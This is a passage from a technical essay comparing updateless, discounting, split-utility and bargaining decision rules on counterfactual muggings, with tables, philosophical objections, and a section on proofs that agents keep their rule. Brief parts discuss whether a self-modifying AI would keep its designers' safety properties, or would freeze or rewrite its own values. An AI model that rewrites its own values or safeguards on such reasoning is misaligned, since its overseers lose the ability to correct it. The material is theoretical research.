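The person then plays games all day in worlds 1 and 2 and never plays in the others. Garrabrant thinks this mishandles the desire to play. Saving the world may matter equally in every possible world, but someone who wants to play a game wants to play it in the world they are in, so hours of play in world 1 do little for the person in world 5.

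The solution is to divide the preference for games into five parties, each with a weight of 1/15 and an interest in only one world. The best share of time to spend saving the world is then (i − 1)/i. If the preference for saving the world were also local, the person would bargain separately in each world and always spend two thirds of their time saving it.

| World | Both preferences global | Only the preference for games local | Both preferences local |
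|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 4 | 1 | 3/4 | 2/3 |
| 5 | 1 | 4/5 | 2/3 |

The middle arrangement resembles Dai's division of the utility function, because it keeps altruistic concern for all the worlds and treats self-interest as local. It also makes good use of the differences between the worlds. When effort in each world is weighted by how effective it is there, the total is 10 in both of the last two columns, but the person has about 37 percent more time for games in the middle column.

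However, Demski's choice of fallback would prevent this trade. A person who updates knows which world they are in and follows the last column, which leaves more time for games in worlds 4 and 5 than the middle column does. Protecting every local preference would mean spending no more than two thirds of the time on saving the world in any of the worlds, and the fallback already spends that much in all of them. As in the mugging, the guarantee against doing worse than an updating agent removes the gains that made an updateless bargain attractive.

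### Enemies, bystanders and lizards

*Geometric UDT* acknowledges that two exactly opposed hypotheses can prevent the rule from favoring any improvement. Suppose each puppy adds utility under one hypothesis and subtracts the same amount under another, while only rainbows matter under a third. A policy that makes more rainbows than the fallback and the same number of puppies is better under the third hypothesis and no worse under the others. But the gains under the first two are zero, so the product of the gains is zero, and the rule is indifferent between this policy and the fallback. A hypothesis under which the agent's choice makes no difference has the same effect.

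Bargaining theory normally assumes that every party stands to gain. One fix is to drop from the product any hypothesis that cannot gain, while still rejecting policies that would make it worse off. The agent would then make the extra rainbows. This doesn't help if the agent considers so many utility functions that each has an exact negative, which Demski expects to be common with machine learning techniques. Any change that matters is then a loss under some hypothesis, so the agent can only update. Demski suggests requiring Pareto-optimality only for a "winning coalition" of hypotheses that very probably includes human values. But choosing the coalition again requires judging which hypotheses deserve to count.

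A commenter on *Geometric UDT* pointed out that the formula can favor a policy that is worse than the fallback under every hypothesis. If a policy scores 10 below the fallback under each of two hypotheses, the product of its gains is +100, while the fallback's product is zero. The usual bargaining condition that no party may fall below the fallback rules out such policies. The commenter also worried that exponents give improbable hypotheses more weight when gains are smaller than 1. This worry is mistaken because changing the units of a gain multiplies every policy's score by the same factor, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

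The exponents remove the arbitrary effect of listing a hypothesis more than once. Suppose two hypotheses bargain over 100 units and get nothing if they fail to agree. If the agent lists the first hypothesis twice, the rule without exponents maximises x²(100 − x) and gives that hypothesis about 67 units instead of 50. With exponents, the two copies split the original's weight, so the hypothesis still gets 50. But the exponents don't determine whether the agent should separate heads from tails, because these are different hypotheses and not copies.

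They also don't stop an improbable hypothesis from blocking a policy. In 2024, Demski hoped that bargaining might justify mostly ignoring Lizard World, on the grounds that its demands were "too greedy". The lizards there reward anyone whose policy is to update, so the fallback already earns the full reward under that hypothesis. If the agent paid Omega on Earth, it would lose that reward. The bargaining agent therefore refuses to pay, even if the reward is one cent and the chance of being in Lizard World is one in a billion. An ordinary updateless agent would ignore the lizards at those odds. The rule works better against lizards who reward sacrifices on Earth, because those sacrifices would put the Earth hypothesis below its fallback.

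### Whether always making rainbows is a mistake

One reader of *Geometric UDT* doubted that the second puppies-and-rainbows example contains a mistake. The reader argued that if neither hypothesis makes it matter which world is real, the machine has no reason to find out and should make rainbows because they are easier to produce. The reader suggested that the opposite intuition comes from people's desire to follow a process they trust to discover their values, which the example leaves out, and that a well-built machine would follow that process. Another reader proposed giving the machine a preference for fitting its actions to the values it observes locally, which would prevent the problem.

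Demski agreed that the machine should always make rainbows if the 50 percent probabilities are the best description of what people want. But Demski argued that if the probabilities reflect ignorance about people's true values, people should prefer the bargaining rule because they know it is better by those values, whatever those values are.

The payoffs don't support such a strong claim. If people value puppies, the bargaining rule gives them 90 and always making rainbows gives them nothing. If they value rainbows, the rule gives them 100 when they could have had 200. The rule only guarantees that they do at least as well as with an updating machine, and this guarantee lowers expected utility by 5 units under the honest prior.

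Such a guarantee is most attractive when the prior is a rough guess. If the probability that people value puppies rises from 0.50 to 0.53, an updateless machine switches from making only rainbows to making only puppies, while the bargaining machine still makes whatever people turn out to value. But if rainbows were worth ten times as much, keeping the guarantee would mean losing 455 units out of a possible 1,000, and people confident in the figures would have good reason to do without it.

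## Whether an intermediate position would leave itself unchanged

Before the toss in a counterfactual mugging, an updating agent that can rewrite its own program wants to change its decision rule, while an updateless agent does not. An agent with an intermediate rule may or may not want to change it, depending on whether the weights the rule gives to possible worlds change as the agent learns.

### The instability of a fixed discount

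After tails, a discounting agent pays the mugger only if λb > c. Before the toss it has not excluded either side of the coin, so it values a policy of paying at (b − c)/2, which is positive whenever b is greater than c. The agent's earlier and later judgements therefore conflict when

c < b < c/λ

For prizes in this band, the agent wants to bind itself to pay before the toss, but if it has not done so, it refuses to pay after tails. Suppose λ is 0.5, the payment is $100 and the prize is $150. Before the toss, paying is worth ½ × 150 − ½ × 100 = $25, so the agent would give up to $25 for a contract that forced it to pay. After tails, paying is worth 0.5 × ½ × 150 − ½ × 100 = −$12.50.

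| λ | Band of prizes for a $100 payment | Value of a binding contract at the top of the band |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | $100 to $101.01 | $0.51 |
| 0.5 | $100 to $200 | $50 |
| 0.1 | $100 to $1,000 | $450 |
| 0.01 | $100 to $10,000 | $4,950 |
| 0 | Anything above $100 | No limit |

The band disappears only when λ is 1, but the possible loss is small when λ is close to 1. If rewriting its program cost a dollar, an agent with a λ of 0.99 would leave itself unchanged if it expected only one $100 game, but would rewrite itself if it expected several such games near the top of the band.

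When the agent rewrites itself, it gives full weight to the worlds it has not excluded and a share λ to those it has. It judges every future policy by these weights, so it wants its successor to keep them permanently, with no discount for future evidence. The successor is an updateless agent whose prior gives unusually little weight to worlds that its predecessor had already excluded.

### The two-sided mugging

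An agent that refuses the ordinary mugger after tails can say that it lost nothing in the actual world by refusing. This defence fails in a symmetrical game that Chris Leong and the LessWrong user Cousin_it devised independently, and that Leong published as *The Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma*. In Leong's version, Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, and awards $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid had the coin landed the other way. An agent that would pay in both cases gets $9,900 however the coin lands, and one that would refuse in both cases gets nothing.

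With a $150 prize, an agent with a λ of 0.5 evaluates its policies as follows:

| Policy | Result on heads | Result on tails | Value after seeing heads | Value after seeing tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on both sides | $50 | $50 | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| Pay only on heads | −$100 | $150 | −12.5 | 50 |
| Pay only on tails | $150 | −$100 | 50 | −12.5 |
| Refuse on both sides | $0 | $0 | 0 | 0 |

Whichever side the agent sees, it prefers the policy of paying only on the other side, so it refuses to pay. It ends up with nothing, although it could have had $50 for certain by paying on both sides. In general, paying on either side costs ½c and adds λ · ½b, so the agent refuses on both sides when λb < c. Paying on both sides would gain it b − c however likely heads was, so a mistaken prior can't explain the loss.

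At Leong's original stakes, an agent refuses to pay only if its λ is below 0.01. In a 2026 version, *The Refined Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma*, Omega asks for $1 and inflicts $1 million of damage on anyone it predicts would have refused had the coin landed the other way. An agent with a λ above one in a million pays, so this version tests for complete indifference to excluded worlds.

One reader said he would still refuse, since his counterpart for whom the coin landed the other way did not exist and nobody could punish either of them. Another answered that Omega would correctly predict the counterpart's refusal and punish the first reader, who did exist. This is right, because both the prediction and the punishment happen in the actual world. A third reader pointed out that the new version replaces a bribe with extortion, and that giving in to extortion may encourage more of it. Leong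 replied that we should assume nobody will ever know and Omega will never do anything similar again, an assumption the version with a prize doesn't need.

An agent whose weights stay the same whatever it observes can never refuse on both sides. Let v_H and v_T be its weights for heads and tails. It refuses on heads only if v_T · b ≤ v_H · c, and on tails only if v_H · b ≤ v_T · c. Adding these conditions gives

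(v_H + v_T) · b ≤ (v_H + v_T) · c

which is impossible if b is greater than c and at least one weight is positive. An agent with weights of 0.9 for heads and 0.1 for tails refuses on heads and pays on tails. It then gets $150 on heads and loses $100 on tails, which may be an unwise gamble if the coin is fair but isn't a loss on both sides.

### A dilemma about weights

Suppose an agent gives reduced weight to worlds its observations have ruled out. If it fixes the weights in advance, they work exactly like a prior, and the agent is updateless with different probabilities. If the weights depend on what it observes, a predictor can make it lose money in every world, so it has a reason to change itself.

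The two-sided mugging is one case of a more general problem. Suppose an agent weights world A r₁ times as heavily as world B after one observation, but only r₂ times as heavily after another, where r₁ > r₂. For any y between r₂ and r₁, the agent will accept a gain of 1 in A for a loss of y in B after the first observation. After the second, it will accept a loss of slightly more than 1 in A for a gain of slightly less than y in B. A predictor that makes the outcomes in both worlds depend on which trades the agent would accept can therefore leave it with a net loss in both.

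For example, an agent with a λ of 0.5 that sees heads will accept a gain of $100 on heads in exchange for a loss of $100 on tails. If it sees tails, it will accept a gain of $90 on tails in exchange for a loss of $110 on heads. Together, these choices lose the agent $10 however the coin lands.

Without a predictor, what the agent would do on tails does not affect what happens on heads, so nobody can exploit the agent this way. But in such cases the discount also makes no difference to the agent's choices.

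Leong couldn't see any obvious intermediate position, and thought that evaluating policies only in games like this one would be "an unprincipled fudge". A commenter suggested choosing a number r between 0 and 1, then giving full weight to the branch of possibilities the agent is on and weights of r, r², r³ and so on to branches that separated from it progressively earlier. The commenter outlined this as a possible position without arguing for it.

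Such an agent is less stable than one with a fixed λ. If r is 0.9, it will pay $100 for a $10,000 prize immediately after losing the toss, because the heads world still has a weight of 0.9. After 44 branching points, counting the toss, this weight has fallen to about 0.0097 and the agent refuses to pay. Even after seeing tails, the agent would want to bind itself to pay in case Omega takes a long time to ask.

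### When the other rules become stable

The same two games show when an agent following each of the other rules would want to change. In the table, the payment is $100, and when the agent with a split utility function receives money, a share α of it benefits others.

| Rule | When the agent has no reason to change it | Ordinary mugging: prizes for which it wants to bind itself beforehand | Two-sided mugging with a $150 prize |
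|---|---|---|---|
| Split utility, α = 0.2 | Always for concern for others, but not for self-concern | $100 to $500 | Refuses on both sides |
| Cut-off date before the toss | From the cut-off date | None | Pays on both sides |
| Gauthier's condition | When it is certain to benefit from its commitments | Anything above $100 | Pays on both sides if it committed beforehand |
| Open-minded revision | Until it thinks of a new possibility | None | Pays on both sides |
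| Bargaining between heads and tails | From the bargain, if it keeps the resulting weights | None | Pays on both sides |

Under the split, the share α takes the place of λ, so the band runs from c to c/α. Only the self-regarding part causes instability, because the agent counts its own payoffs under both outcomes of the coin toss beforehand but under only one afterwards. A complete altruist, with an α of 1, has no band.

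An agent with a cut-off date is stable from that date on, because it judges all later policies by the same expected utility, E[U | G], where G is what it knew at the cut-off. Before then, it would want to make the date earlier. Suppose it is noon, the agent will stop updating at midnight, and it will see Omega's coin land at 6 p.m. At Nesov's stakes, it would give up as much as $4,950 to stop updating at noon instead. An agent that updates with a lag has a cut-off that keeps moving, so it is never stable, because at each moment it wants to go on using the prior it has then. An agent that updates on calculations but not observations is stable for coins, but not for digits of pi that it has yet to calculate.

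Gauthier's condition gives different results in the two games. Under it, the agent need not pay the ordinary mugger after tails, however large the prize was. In the two-sided game, an agent that has committed to paying on both sides keeps the commitment, because it gets $50 by doing so and would have had nothing if it had never committed. An agent that first hears of the game after the toss has no such commitment.

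An open-minded agent applies a single prior until it thinks of something new. Whether it would prevent a revision depends on how much it trusts its future thinking. While Alice knows only of normal predictors, she expects to score 0 in Chicken. If she learned that she would later change her plan and swerve, her expected score would fall to −1, so she would give up as much as one unit to prevent the change. But she could also take the discovery as a sign that she is overlooking something, and then she might prefer to let her later self revise the plan.

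Bargaining is stable if the agent bargains once and then keeps the fair weights. If heads and tails are separate hypotheses, paying on both sides of the two-sided game gains $50 under each, so the agent chooses that policy. In the ordinary mugging, it refuses to pay both before and after the toss, so it has no wish to change, even though refusing forgoes an expected gain of $25 under its honest prior when the prize is $150.

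The agent loses this stability if it bargains again after the toss. Once it has seen heads, for example, it assigns tails zero probability, so tails is no longer represented in the negotiation. Whichever way the coin lands, the best policy for that outcome alone is to refuse. The agent then gets nothing, whereas its original bargain would have given it $50.

The same thing happens to the machine that doubled the value under both hypotheses by making rainbows in the puppy world and puppies in the rainbow world. If it bargains again after learning what people value, it makes what they value instead and loses the gain. To remain stable, the agent must let a hypothesis keep its influence after the evidence has ruled it out, which an updating agent does not do.

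### Freeze, rewind or keep

An agent that discovers it is unstable has to decide what to change. In *Where do selfish values come from?*, Dai considers a selfish agent whose concern has narrowed with each observation. It could freeze its values as they are, return them to an earlier state, or keep its unstable way of deciding. These options lead to different choices for our λ = 0.5 agent. Suppose it has just seen tails, the prize was $150, and it expects to play the same game with a new coin next week.

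| Response | Asked for $100 now | Next week, if the new coin lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze the current weights | Refuses | Pays |
| Rewind to the weights before the first toss | Pays | Pays |
| Keep discounting | Refuses | Refuses |

Freezing is the agent's best option by its present standard. Freezing gains it an expected $25 next week, while rewinding would also make it pay $100 now for a prize that it gives only half weight. Dai thinks an artificial agent of this kind would freeze a copy of its current values. A person, however, might decide that letting evidence change their values was a mistake and that they should undo it. Someone who rewinds to before their first observation is no longer selfish at all. Dai also suggests that keeping the instability might be defensible if people value having a way of deciding that isn't too alien to them.

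Commenters on *SUDT* discussed whether an AI that could modify itself would stay selfish. One suggested that it might have little to gain from changing if agents with conflicting preferences could learn to cooperate. It might also worry that it would never have existed if agents like it prevented selfish successors, or it might value selfishness for its own sake. Another noted that changing takes effort and the AI might not bother. Such inaction is most plausible when λ is close to 1 and instability does the AI little harm.

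Dai returned to the question in the 2024 comments on *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*. He argued that if agents that can modify themselves usually stop updating, almost all the agents that ever exist will descend from agents that stopped, so it would be strange if updating were correct. The essay's author replied that an agent should become updateless with respect to the prior it has when it modifies itself, and may use everything it has learned by then. The descendants don't update because their predecessors bound them, which gives an agent that nobody has bound no reason to stop updating.

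Dai then asked why the date of the change should matter so much. Suppose someone resolves today to adopt the prior they have today if they ever conclude that updatelessness is correct. When they reach that conclusion, they may reflect that they would have made the same resolution at fifteen if they had known about updatelessness, and that it is only an accident that they didn't. They could then adopt the prior they had at fifteen instead. The essay's author denied that failing to make the earlier resolution is a mistake from the person's present perspective.

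An agent that follows a fully specified decision theory will freeze the weights it has when it first becomes able to rewrite itself. Dai argues that people do not follow such a theory. They act on whatever philosophical ideas they find convincing, and wanting to be stable doesn't determine which earlier self they should be faithful to.

### Whether the later self has a reason to care

These responses assume that instability is a defect, which Christiano denies. On his view, the discounting agent may have every reason to sign a contract before the toss, but once the coin has landed tails, the fact that it would have signed one gives it no reason to pay.

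An agent in an intermediate position may still have reason to make preparations. A reply in the discussion of Christiano's argument says that someone whose preferences will change at random into either A or B should be willing to pay for them to become a suitable mixture of the two. In the two-sided mugging, an updating agent ends up caring only about heads or only about tails and refuses to pay in either case, whereas an agent that gives them equal weight pays and gets $50.

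Philosophers have developed a more general version of Christiano's view. Hedden (2015), in *Time-Slice Rationality*, argues that, for judging rationality, the relation between one person at two times is not importantly different from the relation between two people. On his view, what someone ought to believe at a given time does not depend directly on what they believe at other times, and their beliefs about their own past or future opinions have the same role as their beliefs about other people's opinions.

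One of Hedden's arguments uses a machine that destroys a traveller in New York and creates exact duplicates in Los Angeles and San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether either duplicate is the original traveller. Hedden points out that we can use each duplicate's evidence to work out what that duplicate should believe without settling this disagreement. He concludes that the requirements of rationality should not mention personal identity.

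He then considers bets like those philosophers use to show that people should update consistently. Someone thinks E has a probability of 0.5 and that H has a probability of 0.75 if E is true, but will assign H only 0.65 on learning E. A bookmaker can offer this person bets before and after they learn whether E is true. Each bet looks fair to them at the time, but together the bets lose the person $5 whatever happens.

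Hedden sees this as a prisoner's dilemma between the earlier and the later self. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two prisoners does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Two people can reach a bad joint result without either being irrational, and Hedden sees no reason to assume that one person's earlier and later selves cannot. The two-sided mugging has a similar structure, in which the two prisoners are the self that sees heads and the self that sees tails.

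Hedden's principles do not themselves favour updating in these games. He believes there is a uniquely rational prior, which each self should combine with its present evidence to form its beliefs. An agent could be updateless by using that same prior to choose its policies, without referring to any earlier self. His view does remove the argument that an agent must be updateless because its earlier self would have wanted it to be.

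Podgorski objects in *A Reply to the Synchronist* that some rational requirements apply to processes that take time, such as reasoning. If carrying out a plan is such a process, refusing to pay after resolving to do so might be a fault in the process as a whole. Hedden replies in *Mental Processes and Synchronicity* (2016) that Podgorski's cases are unconvincing. He allows that some requirements may apply to processes, provided they derive from more basic requirements on what a person should think at each moment.

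### Intending and binding

Anthony DiGiovanni uses Hedden's view to argue against updateless choice. If an earlier self can bind the later one, it should do so, and the later self then has nothing to decide. But intending the later self to pay doesn't bind it. The later self is no more obliged to comply than other people are to follow a social norm that one has endorsed.

One objection is that people often carry out their intentions. DiGiovanni answers that they have usually learned nothing relevant between forming the intention and acting on it. In other cases, the intention itself changes what they want. Someone who has worked up the willpower to go to the gym finds it easier to exercise than to go home, and someone who has promised to keep a secret will feel guilty about telling it. DiGiovanni doubts that a person could prepare themselves in the same way to leave money in a transparent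 box, especially if the money stood for whatever they cared about most.

Another objection is that paying is part of the policy that makes the most money. DiGiovanni replies that this is true only according to the prior, which the later self no longer has, so the objection is circular.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks a harder question about Parfit's hitchhiker. If the traveller in the desert would gladly arrange for a bomb to blow off their arm in town unless they paid the driver, why not skip the bomb and pay? DiGiovanni compares this with asking why the traveller's mother, who values the traveller's life just as much, shouldn't burn $5 in town when a harmless driver demands it. By then the traveller is safe, so burning the money would achieve nothing.

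The comparison shows that sharing someone's goals doesn't by itself give a person a reason to pay. It fits less well in another respect, because the driver agreed to the rescue on the basis of a prediction about the traveller, not about the mother. If the traveller would not have paid, they would probably still be in the desert. DiGiovanni answers that the later self is certain of having been rescued and can't make the rescue any more likely by paying. This answer is consistent, but it assumes that an agent should choose according to what it knows now, which proponents of updatelessness dispute.

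DiGiovanni accepts that it might be useful to convince oneself of updatelessness in advance. But people may overestimate how firmly their intentions bind them, and then pay after tails even though they were never predictable enough to win the prize on heads. In some cases there was also no earlier self to make a commitment, as when Omega's coin decided the colour of the sky.

### Trade between correlated selves

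A self that sees heads and one that sees tails might still cooperate if they reason alike. A reader of *The Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma* argued that he would pay in that game without caring about his counterpart, because his choice was strong evidence of his counterpart's choice, and his own prize depended on what his counterpart chose. He compared the game to a prisoner's dilemma between identical twins, one in a green room and one in a blue room, where the colour shouldn't affect what either does.

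Let δ be the amount by which paying raises the agent's probability that it would also have paid on the other side. An updating agent that takes such evidence into account values paying at δb − c, so it pays when δ is greater than c/b. With a $150 prize, δ must be above two thirds. A discounting agent pays when

(λ + δ) · b > (1 + λδ) · c

so an agent with a λ of 0.5 needs a δ of only more than 0.25. If δ is 1, both agents pay whenever the prize exceeds the payment. The double refusal is therefore a problem mainly for agents that treat the two choices as independent.

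Leong eventually accepted this argument and suggested asking for $200 on tails and $100 on heads, so that deciding consistently wouldn't automatically mean paying both times. But with a $10,000 prize, an updating agent will pay $200 if δ is above 0.02. The agent would refuse only if the unequal payments removed nearly all the correlation.

Correlation does not help in the ordinary mugging. Omega asks for money only on tails, so no choice on heads could benefit the person who has seen tails. A reader of Christiano's argument similarly argued that future selves that reason alike can often make mutually beneficial trades without fixing their values in advance. Fixing them mainly adds one-way transfers, from selves well placed to give help to selves well placed to receive it. It can also change which selves come to exist.

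The instability band in the ordinary mugging consists entirely of such transfers. The earlier self favours them because it does not yet know which side it will be on, and the later self pays for them. A defender of a discount can explain away the certain loss in the two-sided game by appealing to correlation, and deny that the later self in the ordinary game owes anybody $100. This defence works only for agents whose choices are correlated. It also explains why an unstable agent may not be irrational, but it doesn't stop such an agent from rewriting itself.

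### Proofs that an agent would keep its rule

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) set out conditions under which an updateless agent would leave itself unchanged. They say that a set of properties "tiles" if an agent with those properties isn't motivated to change them over time. For practical purposes, they want to know whether an AI system would keep the safety properties its designers gave it.

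Their simplest theorem is about an agent that chooses a complete policy, which may include actions that modify the agent. For any policy π, let eff(π) be a policy that produces the same outward behaviour without self-modification. The theorem assumes "policy fairness", which means that

E[U | π] = E[U | eff(π)]

so the agent's success depends on how it behaves, not on whether it changed itself to behave that way. Whatever the agent could achieve by modifying itself, it can then achieve equally well without doing so. It therefore never strictly prefers to modify itself.

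This argument doesn't apply to a discounting agent in the mugging, even if the game is fair. Paying without a contract would be just as good as paying with one, but after tails the agent won't pay without one. The argument works only if the agent keeps the same probabilities throughout. It applies to an agent with a cut-off date if we replace the prior with the agent's probabilities at that date, and to a bargaining agent that permanently adopts the fair weights.

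Demski and his co-authors find this theorem unsatisfying because a single calculation settles everything, so the agent never has to trust a later decision. Real agents have to work out some things as they go. A more realistic result should allow an agent to trust its later self without knowing exactly what that self will do.

They therefore turn to Dai's original version of updateless choice, which selects one response at a time while still using the prior. An agent using this version can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it presses a red or a green button twice, with its memory of the first choice erased in between, and knows at each choice whether it is the first or the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks the other choice will be red with a probability above two thirds, it presses red, so it may press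 red both times. Such an agent would want to modify itself, so any theorem about it has to exclude such coordination failures.

The strongest theorem in *Understanding Trust* shows that this agent does not strictly prefer to modify itself under five assumptions:

- Each self-modifying action changes exactly one other response and cannot force further modifications.
- Taking such an action has the same expected utility as pretending to take it and then choosing the new response anyway.
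- The agent expects to do at least as well by letting its later self work out the best response as it would by specifying that response now.
- The agent expects the response its later self considers best to remain best when combined with its own best current action.
- The agent knows that its later self will follow the same decision rule, though not what that self will choose.

Demski and colleagues acknowledge that the limits on self-modification are severe and that the third assumption is very strong, comparing the assumption to a chess player knowing how good their next move will be before knowing what it is. They also say that an agent's early beliefs are nearly arbitrary while it is still working out mathematical facts. Their theorems do not yet show that such an agent could safely keep the prior it starts with.

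However, an updateless agent can sometimes use evidence without changing its weights, as in Dai's urn. In another example from *Understanding Trust*, Omega uses a coin whose bias is equally likely to have any value, and lets the agent watch some practice tosses. Omega asks for $10 if the final toss lands heads and offers a $100 prize if it lands tails. In one version, Omega bases the prize on what the agent would have done after seeing the same practice tosses. The agent should pay if the probability of heads, given those tosses, is below 10/11. After eight practice tosses that all land heads, this probability is 9/10 and the agent pays. After ten such tosses, it is 11/12 and the agent refuses.

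In the other version, Omega awards the prize with the probability that the agent would pay, averaged over every sequence of practice tosses it might have seen. The agent should then pay regardless of what it has seen, as if the coin were fair. It uses the same prior in both versions, and acts as if it has updated on the practice tosses only when Omega's prediction takes them into account. Anyone who wants a middle position mainly so that an agent can learn from this kind of evidence can therefore have a stable agent that does so, provided that the agent understands how the predictor works and starts with a good enough prior.

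## Decision problems that tell the proposals apart

It is easier to observe which offers an agent accepts than whether it would want to rewrite itself. The table below gives each rule's verdict on eight problems. All are familiar except the one about doses of medicine.

The predictors are always right, except the one in the button problem, which is wrong one time in a hundred. Coins are fair, and each dollar or dose is worth one unit. Unless the table gives other figures, Omega asks for $100 and offers $10,000. The discounting agent has a λ of 0.5. The agent with a split utility function passes on a fifth of its money to others, so its α is 0.2. Neither agent treats its choice after one coin result as evidence about its choice after the other.

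The agent with a cut-off date stopped updating as an adult, shortly before each game began. The agent that follows Gauthier's condition makes a separate commitment for each game whenever it can do so in advance. The open-minded agent starts with an accurate prior, and the bargaining agent falls back on updating.

| Problem | Discount | Split utility | Cut-off date | Gauthier's condition | Open-minded revision | Bargaining |
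|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mugging, $10,000 prize | Pays | Pays | Pays | Refuses | Pays | Depends |
| Mugging, $101 prize | Refuses | Refuses | Pays | Refuses | Pays | Depends |
| 100 doses for 101, strangers only | Refuses | Pays | Pays | Depends | Pays | Depends |
| Hitchhiker, in town | Depends | Depends | Pays | Pays | Pays | Pays |
| Button problem | Presses | Depends | Does not press | Depends | Does not press | Depends |
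| Sky-colour mugging | Depends | Depends | Refuses | Refuses | Depends | Depends |
| Two-sided mugging, $150 prize | Refuses | Refuses | Pays | Pays | Pays | Pays |
| Same coin, every week | Always pays | Always pays | Always pays | Never pays | Pays until it revises its prior | Depends |

A fully updateless agent whose prior predates all the evidence pays in every row and does not press the button. An updating agent never pays, and it presses the button if it treats its own choice as evidence about what happened to humanity.

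The bargaining agent's decision usually depends on how it divides its prior. It refuses every one-sided mugging if heads and tails are separate hypotheses, and pays if they belong to the same one. The division makes no difference in the two-sided game or the hitchhiker's case, because paying is better in every possible world. In the button problem, the agent leaves the button alone if its hypotheses are survival and extinction, because not pressing avoids an expected loss under both. But if each of the four possible worlds is a separate hypothesis, not pressing brings no gain in two of them, so the product of the gains is zero and the agent is indifferent between leaving the button alone and the fallback of pressing it.

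In the hitchhiker's case, the discount and the split both depend on where the utility scale has its zero. Whether the split agent presses the button depends on how much it would personally enjoy living in a flourishing civilisation. Gauthier's condition does not specify how the agent should estimate its prospects. An agent that considers only what pressing would cause does not press the button, while one that treats pressing as evidence of good prospects may press it.

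The sky-colour mugging tests how far back the prior goes. An agent with a cut-off date refuses because it already knew the colour of the sky at that date. The discount, the split and the open-minded rule specify how to use a prior, but not whether it should date from before the agent first saw the sky. At these stakes, all three pay if it does and refuse if it doesn't.

If Omega asks for money every week because of the same coin toss, an agent with a fixed λ gives the same answer each time. One commenter on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* was content to keep paying for another fifty years. At $100 a week, that would cost $260,000, compared with a gain of $26 million if the coin had landed heads.

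### A hundred doses for a hundred and one

The discount and the split are hard to tell apart when the money is mostly for the agent. A case that affects only strangers distinguishes them. Suppose an agent controls 100 doses of medicine, each of which will cure one stranger. Omega tosses a coin and, on tails, asks the agent to give up all the doses. On heads, Omega supplies 101 doses to strangers, but only if the agent would have given up the 100 on tails. The coin lands tails.

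Before the toss, a policy of giving up the doses is worth ½ × 101 − ½ × 100, or half a dose. Once the coin has landed tails, a discounting agent with λ = 0.5 values the policy at 0.5 × ½ × 101 − ½ × 100 = −24.75 doses, so it keeps the medicine, just as it refuses when the prize is $101.

The split agent has nothing personal at stake, so its α doesn't matter. The other-regarding part of its utility function still gives the heads world full weight, so the agent gives up the doses for an expected gain of half a dose.

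| Value of complying, after tails | $101 prize, mostly for the agent | 101 doses for strangers |
|---|---|---|
| Discount, λ = 0.5 | −24.75 | −24.75 |
| Split, α = 0.2 | −39.90 | +0.50 |

The split agent therefore refuses to risk its own $100 for $101, but leaves 100 actual patients untreated so that 101 others would have been treated in a world that didn't come about. The patients might reasonably object, and the agent can answer only that the policy would have cured slightly more people on average, as an updateless agent would.

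Gauthier's condition compares how well things go for the agent with and without the commitment. Its verdict is unclear because this comparison may or may not include the agent's concern for strangers. If it does, keeping the commitment is worth −100 and never having made it is worth 0, so the agent keeps the medicine. If the comparison covers only the agent's own life, both values are 0. The condition favours keeping a commitment when the two are equal, so the agent gives up the doses.

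People may also refuse because they dislike taking medicine away from patients who are expecting it. We can test for this by replacing the heads world with a second, real city. If the agent gives up 100 doses in the first city, Omega will send 101 to the second. No world has been excluded, so both rules recommend the exchange. Someone who accepts it between cities but refuses it in the mugging seems to care less about strangers because they are in an excluded world, which fits the discount but not the split.

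For real people, an offer of 150 doses would be a better test than 101, because even slight doubt about Omega makes 101 a bad bet. A discounting agent with λ = 0.5 still refuses at 150, while the split agent gains an expected 25 doses.

### Reading a rule off behaviour

One can estimate λ by raising the prize until the agent pays. If the agent starts paying at prize b, λ is c/b. An agent that gives up $100 for $500 but not for $300 has a λ between 0.20 and 0.33. If Omega is right with probability q, the estimate becomes c/((2q − 1)b). An agent that starts paying $100 when the prize reaches $400 has a λ of 0.25 if Omega is infallible, but about 0.31 if Omega is right 90 percent of the time.

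The switching point also narrows down which rule the agent follows. An agent that starts paying as soon as the prize exceeds the payment may be updateless, have a cut-off date or be open-minded. The sky-colour mugging can distinguish an updateless agent from one with a cut-off date. One can identify an open-minded agent by suggesting a possibility it has never considered, as when Alice first thinks of crazy predictors, and seeing whether it changes its plan.

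An agent that never pays, however large the prize, may be one that updates, one that follows Gauthier's condition, or one that bargains between heads and tails. In the two-sided mugging, the updating agent refuses and the other two pay. If the agents first hear of this game after the toss, the one following Gauthier's condition refuses because it has no commitment to keep, but a bargaining agent that uses its original weights still pays.

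If the agent switches somewhere in between, the observer can change who receives the prize. A discounting agent's switching point will stay the same, while a split agent's will fall as more of the prize goes to strangers.

These two rules are special cases of a more general one, in which the agent has one discount weight for its own fortunes, λ_self, and another for other people's, λ_other. When a share α of its money benefits others, it pays if

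(αλ_other + (1 − α)λ_self) · b > c

The uniform discount makes the two weights equal, while the split sets λ_self to 0 and λ_other to 1. We can measure λ_self with a purely personal prize and λ_other with a prize for strangers. Someone who gives up $100 only for a personal treat worth at least $400, and 100 doses only for at least 125, has a λ_self of 0.25 and a λ_other of 0.8. Many people may be like this, and neither of Dai's suggestions describes them exactly.

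### Distrust of the predictor

An agent may refuse Omega because it suspects a lie. Let r be the probability it gives to Omega's honesty, and suppose a dishonest Omega would collect the payment but never award the prize. An otherwise updateless agent pays when

rb > c

which is the discounting agent's condition with r in place of λ.

Being asked for money can itself be a reason for doubt. An honest Omega asks only on tails, but a swindler could claim that the coin landed tails every time. If h is the prior probability of honesty, a policy of paying is worth h(b − c)/2 − (1 − h)c, which is positive when

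h/(2 − h) > c/b

The left-hand side is the probability that Omega is honest, given that it has asked. A fully updateless agent that initially thought honesty and fraud equally likely therefore behaves as if its λ were one third.

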